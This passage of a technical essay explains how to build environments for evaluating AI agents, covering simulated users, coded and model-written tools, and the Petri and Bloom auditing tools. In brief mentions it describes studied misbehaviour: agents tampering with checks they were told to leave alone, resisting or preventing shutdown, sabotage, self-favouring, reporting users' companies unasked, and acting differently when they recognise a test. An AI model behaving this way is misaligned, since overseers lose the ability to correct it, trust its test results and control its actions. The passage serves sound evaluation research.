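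A more direct test of a simulator is to compare its responses with the output of real code, as Liu and colleagues did. That requires a coded version of the application, which most people who use a simulator don't have.

### A different customer for the same agent

Even if the application is ordinary code, a language model can affect the score by playing the customer. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, two widely used tests, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The agent follows a written policy and works on a database implemented in code. The simulated customer gets private instructions containing a goal and some facts, and the grader mainly checks the final state of the database.

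Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models in turn play the customer, on 375 tasks in this format. The agent's mean reward, which is its success rate averaged over four domains, ran from .644 to .796. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for half of that range, because the next-lowest customer gave .720. The effect also depended on the domain:

| Domain | Tasks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
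|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

Each customer model attempted each task only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a 30-point gap on 114 retail tasks is far too large for chance to explain.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the customers followed their own instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of pass-or-fail criteria for every task, about six on average, and graded the conversations against them. In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the customer failed at least one criterion. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions forbid. At the refund desk, a customer might open with "order 1042, 80 dollars, delivered on 1 March", which would save the agent a question or a lookup.

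Simulated customers who said too much lowered the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average, whereas those who strayed from their goal lowered it by about 52. But in successful runs with a customer who said too much, the agent made roughly one fewer tool call. An agent can also get the same score with simulated customers that differ in how often they meet their criteria. In telecom, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet met all its criteria in 47% of those conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

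The grading also misses some of the simulated customer's failures. In 54 telecom runs, the customer did not take an action the task required, such as changing a phone setting, but in 23 of these it still passed every criterion.

UserProxyBench tested only one agent, so it can't show whether changing the simulated customer would change which agent wins. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), an agent scored higher after fine-tuning under all three combinations of simulating and judging models, but the gain ranged from 11.7 to 18.1 points depending on the combination.

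A strict simulated user can also narrow the range of agents' scores. The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that offer help unasked, and a simulated user decides whether to accept. The assistants' success rates ranged from 13% to 26% when Claude played the user and from 11% to 44% when Qwen did. An evaluator who chose Claude would need many more runs to tell the same assistants apart.

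Evidence is mixed on whether an agent scores higher when its own model runs the simulation. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle people's emotions, each of two simulators scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. Without those two models, the simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. The proactive assistants showed no such bias, and Claude's offers had the highest acceptance rate whichever model played the user. In the workplace simulations, GPT-5.2 kept 53% of its score when it also played the workplace, while the other agents kept between 36% and 47%. That could be bias towards its own model, but Qwen fell from fourth place to sixth under its own simulator.

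The simulated user can also fail more often with some agents than with others. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, the simulated user failed in 72 of 258 scenarios with GLM 4.6V, compared with 33 with Kimi 2.6. Excluding those scenarios did not change the ranking, but the agents' scores then covered different sets of scenarios.

### Simulated customers and real ones

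Two simulated customers could give identical scores and both be unlike any person. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at both problems using the 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They tried four models as the customer, with three passes each:

| Customer | Success rate | Standard deviation over three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
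| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The difference of almost 9 points between the two Sonnet models is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only three passes. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't tell whether the difference comes from Sonnet 4.5's greater ability or from its having seen the tasks in training.

They then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's difficulty level was based on how many times the agent had passed it in five earlier runs with GPT-4o playing the customer. With participants in the United States, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five earlier runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five.

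The 30.8% is partly an effect of selection. If a task was picked because all five runs failed, they may have failed by chance, and reruns would tend to do better even with the same simulated customer. Selection doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0% as easily.

The agent's score with real customers also depends on which customers take part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of the four models.

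Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer on 165 shop and airline tasks, then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in both cases. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

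The likely reason is that simulated customers are easy to serve. They tend to give complete information early, stay polite and go along with the agent after it makes an error. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one air purifier return, the GPT-4o customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight and gave details only when the agent asked.

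When four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people played the user, success rates were lower than with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to realism. A simulated customer can therefore also be too hard to serve, for reasons unrelated to how people behave.

Prompting the simulated customer to act more like a person did not fix the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the model now expressed uncertainty too often, and its overall similarity to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. This was a small experiment with one prompt. Averaging over several customer models wouldn't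 solve the problem either, since most of them differ from people in the same direction.

### Whether a quality score catches a bad simulated user

An evaluator could instead score candidate users in advance and reject the poor ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether the available scores are good enough to do this. They started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like web apps and design files. A simulated user replayed each session twice, once normally and once with one of ten kinds of planted fault, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal, stopping early or favouring a particular agent. A set of metrics counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell.

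Metrics from three earlier projects detected six, five and six of the ten faults. The fourth set, the behavioural index from the comparison with 451 people, detected none. None of the four detected favouritism towards one agent, even though it shifted the agents' scores and ranks. Favouritism is about the worst fault a simulated user can have in a fair comparison of agents. Some combined scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work.

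The new metrics from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults. The result is less impressive because the same team chose the faults and designed the metrics, and a fault counted as detected if any one metric's score fell. Detecting a fault on average is also much easier than spotting it in a single conversation. When the team set a threshold that let through 5% of replays with faults in the user's goal, constraints, style, language or role, their best metric kept only 10% of the sound replays.

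They also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and none was best at everything. The simulated user that ranked the nine agents best agreed with a ranking based on real people's reactions on about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. The one with the highest overall score resembled real users more closely but agreed on about 26 pairs, so a more lifelike simulated user is not necessarily better at ranking agents. The reference ranking also has a weakness, because a language model labelled the real people's reactions.

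### Where the choice of user hardly mattered

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 516 tasks built on the coded environment AppWorld. Each task has a deliberate gap, conflict or need for approval that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. A model plays the user, working from a fixed list of questions and answers. When the agent sends a question, the model checks whether it matches an entry on the list. If it does, the model gives that answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. For a customer at a refund desk, one entry might give the order number as 1042, and another might say that 40 dollars would be acceptable if a full refund is impossible.

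With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. A run counted as successful only if the agent also asked every necessary question. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the three simulated users, about what chance could produce on 516 tasks. They also read 312 of the simulated user's replies and found 4 (1.3%) wrong. Those replies came from the simpler tasks, which have one kind of interaction each.

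The range between the best and worst result tends to grow with the number of models tried, so the standard deviation is a better basis for comparison. Calculated in the same way for each experiment, it looks like this:

| Experiment | Agent | Customer models | Success rates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 64.4–79.6% | 4.9 points |
| The same, without GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | 6 | 72.0–79.6% | 3.1 points |
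| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 | 67.0–75.9% | 3.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 39.2–44.5% | 2.2 points |

The obvious explanation is that a fixed list leaves the user less room to vary, but none of these experiments tested this by running the same tasks and agent with both a tightly limited user and a free one. The τ-bench customers also had private facts and rules, and the instructions in UserProxyBench explicitly told them to wait for the agent's questions. If tighter limits are the reason, limits on what the user may do probably matter as well as limits on what it knows. The AppWorld-UL user speaks only when the agent sends it a question, while a τ-bench customer opens the conversation, can steer it and helps decide when it ends.

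In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, the simulated user broke the interaction rules in 4 of 50 tasks with the original prompt, for instance by approving several steps at once. The violations disappeared when a revised prompt spelled out the order of the customer's actions and when to hand control back to the agent. Success rates on the benchmark also differed little between simulated users. But the prompt test counted broken rules rather than changes in the agent's score, so it doesn't show that the stricter prompt made the scores stable.

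The choice of models could explain much of the difference instead. All three simulated users in the AppWorld-UL test were OpenAI models. Removing one weak simulated customer, GPT-5.4-mini, from UserProxyBench lowers its standard deviation to 3.1 points, not far above AppWorld-UL's 2.2. Chen and colleagues might have found a larger spread if they had included a model that played the user as poorly.

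Even the small spread matters when agents score close together. In the main AppWorld-UL results, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% and GLM 5.1 scored 38.9%. GPT-5.5's score differed by 5.3 points between the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 simulated users, so a team that tested the two agents with different users could not tell which was better. This is a good reason to publish the user model's name next to the score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a training recipe, does this for its τ²-bench results, noting that Claude Sonnet 5 played the customer.

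## Choosing between a coded, a simulated and a deliberately varied environment

Before writing any details down, the builder of a refund desk has to decide what will answer the agent's calls. Programmers can write the desk as code with a database. A language model can simulate it, either from a written state and rules or by improvising from a short description. A language model can also write the code before the evaluation, and people then check and freeze it, so no model answers calls during the runs.

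| Environment | Cost | Coverage | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by people | High, for every tool and task | A few applications | Depends on how well the programmers know the real system | High |
| Simulator with written state and rules | A written configuration, then a model call for every response | Almost anything someone can describe | Plausible responses, with frequent errors in the records | Stated facts repeat, but wording and errors may not |
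| Simulator that improvises | A paragraph per scenario, plus model calls | The widest | Uneven, because invented details can look staged | Low |
| Code written by a model, then checked and frozen | About a dollar to generate, plus the checking | Wide, for applications that keep records | The rules may differ from a real business's | High, bugs included |

### Code written by people

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2025) provides a phone-like environment with 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders, settings and similar jobs. Most are Python functions, and many read or change a shared state. For example, the tool for sending a message fails if mobile service is off, and the agent can't turn service on while the phone is in low-battery mode. Because these rules are coded, they apply every time, whereas a simulator could apply them inconsistently.

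Code also lets evaluators withhold information on purpose. In one ToolSandbox task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. The task tests whether the agent notices this gap, which is the same for every agent. GPT-4 made up a timestamp and scored zero. A missing date at an under-specified refund desk is a different problem, because that environment has no settled date.

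This control takes a lot of labour. Two experts produced the 1,032 test scenarios, one writing them and the other playing the agent to check them. Lu and colleagues say that writing the checkpoints for grading requires deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the benchmark hard to extend.

Even this environment isn't fully repeatable, because some tools, such as weather search, call live web services, and GPT-4o plays the user. When GPT-4o knew only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4% of runs and broke its instructions in 6.2%. Lu and colleagues cut these rates to 7.0% and 0.8% by also telling it what the user does and doesn't know and showing it example conversations. The combined rate was about 8% with each of three agents, so these errors probably didn't favour one agent much.

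### Code written by a model

Language models can now do much of the programming. In *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a model planned an application's records, rules and tools, then wrote each tool in Python. Another model sent test calls, including invalid ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A checking model compared each result with the tool's source code and the change in state. Song and colleagues kept an environment if it passed at least 85% of 100 test calls. This produced 191 environments at about $1 each, including 77 cents for testing. Adding a task to an existing environment cost about 6 cents.

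In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 applications with databases for about $57 per hundred. An average application has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. Whenever code crashed, the model that wrote it received the error message and tried again, up to five times. This catches crashes but can miss code that runs and does the wrong thing. When two language models inspected 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. They classified 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, as impossible because of bugs.

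The same two models judged 57.1% and 46.8% of EnvScaler's tasks impossible. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues ran this comparison against a competing project, and Song and colleagues' own quality ratings are much more favourable. But a threshold of 85% still allows 15 wrong results in 100 test calls.

A stronger generator doesn't necessarily produce environments with fewer bugs. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced application code that ran 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5, but a judge found bugs in 89% of its environments and 83% of GPT-5's. Newer models may do better on both measures.

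Freezing the code keeps its bugs. A task that no agent can complete has little effect on a ranking, but bugs that only some agents run into can distort it. Wang and colleagues traced 44% of the bugs they inspected to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. If the refund desk crashes whenever a call leaves out an optional reason for the refund, only agents that leave it out will run into the crash. But the crash happens every time, so an evaluator can find and fix it.

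Both projects made environments for training agents, and training takes hundreds of environments. An evaluator who needs only one, such as a refund desk, can spend days checking it and need not keep its cost to 77 cents. Model-written code, carefully checked by people, is therefore probably the best starting point for applications with records and definite rules.

A generated shop can still have rules that no real shop would use. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their environments leave out delays and network faults. Starting from a real system helps. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a model writes Python copies of real tools from recorded calls, including failed ones. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) argues that freely invented applications tend to resemble one another and to be too easy, and instead converts real tool servers into Python functions.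 *ToolSpace* (2026) fills in an application's starting state with real outputs, such as a list of files from Google Drive. It builds a database only for applications whose state has to persist, and uses saved results for tools such as web search.

### Where a simulator still helps

Some of an environment's responses are hard to code. If the agent can write to a supplier and ask why a product broke, the reply has to fit whatever the agent wrote, and a language model can easily produce one that does.

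A simulator is safer if it doesn't rely on its own memory to keep track of the facts. Hu and colleagues' workplaces leave the state in the simulator's context, whereas *Gecko* (2026) gives its simulator a compact summary of what earlier calls have changed. In a test of this approach, a language-model judge decided whether runs had succeeded. It recognized 96.7% of the successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of the failed runs in both cases. So the simulated responses made a few more successes look like failures.

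Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark supplies the full state and the tool's code, also trained a small model (4 billion parameters) as a simulator. It predicted the exact state in 45.3% of test calls, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning, but it too was almost always wrong when a call made five or more changes. An evaluator who has the tool's code can run that code instead of simulating the tool. At the refund desk, code should handle the dates, balances and refund rules, and a simulator should write only the free text, such as the supplier's reply.

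### The case for variation

Frozen code might seem the right choice wherever someone can write it. But an agent can pass a fixed test without being good at the job. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) demonstrates this with a program that stores one successful sequence of actions for each task and repeats it blindly. If the original agent passes task i with probability pᵢ and gets k attempts at each of N tasks, the blind program's expected score on a deterministic test is

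(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

because it passes every task that the agent solved at least once. An agent with a 30% chance on every task would leave behind recordings that score 97% after ten attempts. The paper calls the demonstration purposely extreme. The practical worry is that an agent's training data may contain solutions to a published test, which would raise its score in the same way.

A fixed environment also covers few situations. Suppose the coded refund desk always has a 30-day window and an order that arrived nine days ago. An agent that checks the window before refunding and an agent that refunds everyone both get full marks. Evaluators can tell them apart only if some orders are too old for a refund. Even a perfect score at this desk is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a hotel booking.

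Agents may also recognize a familiar test and behave differently in it, which matters most in tests for misbehavior. Variation alone doesn't prevent this, because models recognize new scenarios as tests too.

A coded environment can vary between runs and still be repeatable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends random changes controlled by an explicit *random seed*, a number that determines a random-number generator's entire output. A program could use the seed to choose the refund desk's date, refund window, order number and rule on partial refunds. Seed 17 might always produce a 14-day window and an order that arrived 20 days ago, while seed 18 produces a different desk. An agent can't have memorized a desk that didn't exist during its training, and another team can recreate the desk exactly by running the same program with the same seed.

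### Petri, a tool for exploration

Evaluators often don't know in advance which situations to vary. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to search for unexpected behaviour in such cases. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* (unrelated to a random seed), typically a paragraph describing a situation to investigate. An *auditor* model then invents the user, writes the agent's system prompt, makes up tools and writes their results. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A *judge* model scores the conversation for traits such as deception, so researchers know which transcripts to read first.

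In one set of scenarios, the auditor gave agents routine office work at fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some agents reported the company without being asked. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that agents reported less often when they had less authority to act, when the company's leaders weren't involved, or when the wrongdoing was milder. Some agents also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, a test few people would have thought to code in advance.

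Petri is a poor way to rank agents because its auditor reacts to what each agent does, so two agents seldom face the same test. The auditor can also roll back and try several times when an agent behaves well. Anthropic used Petri to compare 14 models with 111 seed instructions, but called the evaluation "very provisional and extremely valuable". Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, recommends a companion tool for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly.

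The details the auditor invents can also reveal that the scenario is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that vague seed instructions often led the auditor to fill the gaps unrealistically, and that concrete background information helped. When the instructions were rewritten, the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test fell by a median of 21.7%. It fell by 37.2% with a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages, and by 47.3% with both changes.

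The changes also altered what the test measured. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the researchers found a likely reason in the transcripts. The opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more ordinary material, so some models missed them. Scores from before and after the changes therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model.

### Bloom, and what a repeated suite shows

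Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. The researcher writes a *seed configuration*, a file with a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and examples and writes an account of what to measure.
2. A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt for the agent.
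3. A model plays the user and the tools while the agent responds.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another judge summarizes the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues' main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more, measured for 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favouring oneself when acting as a neutral judge. They generated three sets of scenarios, or suites, for every pair of model and behaviour. Each suite has 100 runs, for 19,200 runs in all.

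Running the same seed configuration twice gives different transcripts, because Bloom may invent new scenarios and the simulating model adapts to the agent. The rates still differed little between the three suites in most cases, so a Bloom score can be reproducible as an average even when the individual runs are not. However, this was tested only with Claude Opus 4.1 inventing, simulating and judging the scenarios.

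In a separate test of other simulating models, Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 scenarios for each of three unusual traits, with Opus 4.1 always as the judge. They ran each scenario with a normal model and with one instructed to have the trait. A good test should give the two very different scores. For one trait, growing more and more cheerful during a conversation, the scores differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 was the simulating model, but by about 6 points with the others. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 as the simulating model might have concluded that the instructed model barely had the trait.

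The model that writes the scenarios matters too. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, whereas Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant. Two evaluators using different models could start from the same description of political bias and ask very different questions.

Some scenarios also give much less stable scores than others. In a test of 50 scenarios with five runs each, scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour, and varied most for those with middling averages. This is partly because a scenario that averages close to 1 or 10 has little room to vary. But the middling averages generally didn't come from steady scores of 5 and 6. Small differences in the conversation led to high scores in some runs and low scores in others. Slightly changing a scenario, instead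 of repeating it, produced the same pattern.

The judge model also adds variation to the scores. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both had an advantage because the team had refined the judging prompts by studying these two models' mistakes. When judges scored the same transcripts five times, the Claude models' scores hardly ever changed, but GPT-5's varied considerably. The larger spread in one set of shutdown tests seems to come partly from GPT-5's judging and partly from longer conversations.

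In one useful check, Bloom gave clearly higher scores to a model instructed to have an unusual trait than to the normal model for nine of ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often as the instructed model in the transcripts.

Its rankings are less stable. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself, under varied settings. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples and 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation. It was only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned, a level that could easily arise by chance. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every case, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

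For these reasons, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to always cite a Bloom score with its seed configuration. Readers can then see which behaviour, models and settings the score applies to, although the configuration doesn't reproduce the conversations. For tests with a single question and answer, researchers can also fix the exact prompts. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether an agent actually completed a task or to keep conditions identical between runs, so it is unsuitable for deciding which of two agents handles refunds better.

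### More detail can make a test more realistic

A tightly specified environment can feel less artificial than an improvised one. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found this for Petri's coding tests when they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to use instead of making up its own.

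To measure realism, a judge model compared a transcript from a test with one from real use of Claude Code and picked the more realistic one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test about half the time. Across 50 tests, it picked the test 4.6% of the time with the ordinary auditor and 32.8% with the library. The agent in these tests had to repair code and was told to leave the accompanying checks alone, although one check was impossible to pass. Sonnet 4.5's rate of tampering with the checks didn't change significantly, so more realism doesn't always change the score.

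The library supplied material that was both more detailed and real, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Another scenario, in which an agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had the chance to prevent it, suggests that detail alone can help. Even with the library, the judge almost never picked the test as the real transcript. Rewriting the seed instruction to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate at which it did so to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of harmful conversations from real users, so some situations may look like tests however well someone builds them.

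Real material didn't make the improvised tools more consistent, either. Kissane and colleagues analysed the judge's reasons for identifying tests. With real material, those reasons included tests being "too clean" much less often, but inconsistent tool results slightly more often. The researchers think the auditor had more trouble keeping track of a complicated environment. Running the real codebase, instead of having a model simulate its output, should avoid that problem. The evidence is also fairly narrow, since it comes from coding tests and two sets of only 25 to 30 real transcripts. Giving the auditor examples of real users' messages did little to make ordinary chats more realistic.

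### Choosing by purpose

A simulator that improvises is a good choice for finding out what an agent might do, because it can produce situations nobody planned. One transcript is enough to show that a behaviour is possible in that simulation. Researchers should save the transcript and then rebuild the situation with fixed facts to test whether the behaviour happens again and what causes it.

An estimate of how often a behaviour occurs needs a written description of the situations the rate should cover, and a random draw from them. Bloom suits behaviours that take judgement to score, such as flattery, provided that the score comes with the seed configuration. For a task with a checkable result, such as a correct refund, code with recorded random seeds is better. In both cases, the rate applies to the mix of situations drawn. If half the orders at a simulated refund desk are too old for a refund,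 but only one in twenty is at the real shop, the agent's average score will not predict its performance at the shop.

An evaluation meant to rank agents should use a coded environment and give every agent the same set of worlds. The shop could generate 50 refund desks, save the date, window and other rules of each, and have both agents work through all 50. If part of the application needs a simulator, the simulator should use the same model, settings and written facts for both agents, and the agents' runs should alternate.

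An under-specified simulator would also produce 50 different desks, but nobody would have chosen how much they vary, and without a list of them the evaluator couldn't test a third agent on the same desks next month. Evaluators who want variation should sample it deliberately and record each sample.

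## Writing the specification of the application and its user

The refund desk's specification so far contains little more than one order and three tools. A person could probably start work from this, which may be why evaluators write specifications like it. A complete version is longer, but most of what it adds is bookkeeping.

### From records to errors

The first step is to list the kinds of record the application keeps and the fields in each. The refund desk needs orders, customers, refunds, sent emails and the shop's settings. Settings are easy to forget because people think of a refund window as a rule rather than a piece of data. Storing it in a field called `refund_window_days` makes an empty value easy to spot and lets an evaluator change 30 to 14 without rewriting anything else. Song and colleagues had their model plan generated applications in a similar order, starting with the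 state, then the rules, then the tools, and finally the code for each tool.

The next part of the specification is the starting state, with every field of every record filled in. This can be less work than it sounds, because the databases can be small. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that includes refunds and booking changes. The databases for its retail tasks hold only 86 rows in total, and those for its largest domain hold 231. The software restores the same starting state before each attempt, and attempts share no rows.

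A prose summary of the state leaves too many details unspecified. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, the manual for a software kit that simulates tools with a language model, describes one starting state as a database with two named users and no pending invitations, so the simulator would have to invent the users' email addresses. The manual also suggests describing a sales table by its summary statistics, which keeps private data out of the test but requires the simulator to invent the rows.

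The specification then needs to define each tool's inputs, preconditions, changes to the state, output and errors. It also needs to give the order in which the tool checks its preconditions, because that order determines which error the agent sees. Suppose an agent asks for a partial refund of 40 dollars after the window has closed, at a desk that forbids partial refunds. If the desk reports the closed window, the agent will probably stop. If it reports the ban on partial refunds, the agent may try again with the full 80 dollars.

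The specification needs to define the exact output format. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the state correctly for all 20 failed calls but matched the response text in only 15% of them. It usually returned the error message without the surrounding structure, which includes a field marking success or failure. An agent whose code reads that field could break without it.

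Four details cause trouble even in environments written in code:

- **The clock.** Tools should read the time from the state and never from the computer. A frozen clock is simplest. If a task involves waiting, the specification should state how far each action moves the clock.
- **Identifiers.** A counter can number refunds R-1, R-2 and so on. *Gecko* instead tells its simulator to derive identifiers from the call's arguments, so the same arguments give the same identifier. That is stable, but two identical emails could end up with one identifier between them.
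- **Sort order.** Every list needs a sorting rule, a tie-breaker and a page length. *World State Generator* (2026), which builds small test worlds from database rows, fixes its lists at ten rows per page. If the sorting varied, an agent that reads only the first page would see different records in different runs.
- **Randomness.** If some payments fail at random, a recorded seed should decide which ones. It is better to tie each draw to the order than to the next number in a sequence. Otherwise an agent that makes one extra call shifts all the later draws, and its payment may fail when another agent's goes through.

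The last step is to decide what happens when a call falls outside all of these rules.

### The closed-world rule

Under the *closed-world rule*, anything not in the state doesn't exist, and a call the specification doesn't define returns a fixed error and changes nothing. Unlisted rules don't exist either, so the desk may refuse a refund only for a reason on its list. The name comes from databases, where a query for a missing record returns nothing.

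*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, PayPal's system for producing training conversations. Under its rule, the state may contain a fact only if the fact was there at the start or a tool with write permission created it.

Gecko's prompt has the opposite rule. When an agent searches for a record that isn't in the state, the simulator must invent a realistic one instead of reporting that it found nothing. This makes some sense for Gecko, which lets an agent rehearse its calls before using the real tools. The simulator may not have the real records, and a "not found" error would end the rehearsal. In an evaluation, the rule would be harmful. Suppose an agent mistypes order number 1042 as 1024. A closed-world desk returns `order_not_found`, and the agent can correct itself. Under Gecko's rule, the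 desk instead returns a plausible order for a customer who doesn't exist, and the agent may go on to refund it.

The rule would have excluded the two empty exam rooms that GPT-5.2 added to the simulated emergency department. It would also have excluded an error that Liu and colleagues describe, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 received a call to analyse one stock, Toyota, but reported analysing two and added a full set of results for Sony to the state. Invented refusals, such as rejecting valid latitudes, also break the rule.

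Putting the rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee a simulator will follow it. StateGen relies on prompts, and models in Liu and colleagues' tests contradicted facts they had been given. Code enforces the rule more reliably. In *MCP-Persona*, the generated code for a calendar tool checks that the calendar exists before adding an event.

The closed-world rule can penalise agents for trying sensible things that nobody foresaw. An agent might call `get_order` with the customer's email address because it doesn't have the order number. Many real shops would find the order that way, but this desk returns an error. If one agent tends to search by email and another asks for the number, the specification gives the second agent an unintended advantage. Hu and colleagues list handling unexpected inputs among the advantages of language models over rule-based simulators. That's plausible, but a graceful response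 doesn't help much in a comparison if it differs between runs.

A better remedy is to give undefined calls their own error code, such as `unsupported`, and to read them all after a few trial runs. If a call was reasonable, the evaluator adds it to the specification and reruns every agent on the new version. Changing the rules for only the agent that made the call would make the scores incomparable.

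Evaluators can also make a missing feature part of the task. In one task by Chen and colleagues, the user asks for an order with a gift-card message, which no tool can add. When the agent reports this, the user offers to place the order personally and asks the agent to request payment from a friend instead. Because the evaluators planned for the missing feature, every agent that reports it gets the same alternative.

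### Binding a simulator to the specification

If part of the application needs a language model, a program should still store the application's state, or facts can be lost. Strands Agents' simulator checks the form of each response but relies on a prose description and a history of calls for the state. By default, the history keeps only the 20 most recent calls, so a refund issued in the first call would be dropped from it after the twenty-first.

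Even with a complete history, models often fail to predict how an environment will respond. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict the response to the final call in an interaction, given the history before it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 49.6% of 1,632 items. Average success across the models was 43.5% when the call changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed records beyond those it named. Almost all the items in that last group are long artificial audits, so their length may explain the low score as much as the indirect changes do.

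The researchers also read 22 items closely and found that the models differed mostly in the hidden state they tracked, not in how they applied the rules. In one audit, a value changed repeatedly over 720 turns without appearing in the text. Grok 4.6 applied the right formulas to 262 when the true value was 89. A program that stored the value would have avoided this error.

An evaluator can bind a simulator to the specification like this:

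1. A program stores the state outside the model.
2. When a call arrives, the program checks the tool's name and arguments and returns a fixed error if they are invalid.
3. The program sends the model the current state, the call and the tool's rules.
4. The model returns a response and a list of changes. Each change adds, modifies or deletes one field, as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.
5. The program checks the list against the schema (the allowed fields and their types) and the rules. For example, `get_order` may not change anything, and nobody can get back more than they paid.
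6. If the list passes, the program applies it, filling in times and identifiers itself. If not, the model tries again, up to a fixed limit.

If the model reaches the limit, the run should stop and count as a failure of the environment. Counting it against the agent would lower the agent's score for something it didn't do.

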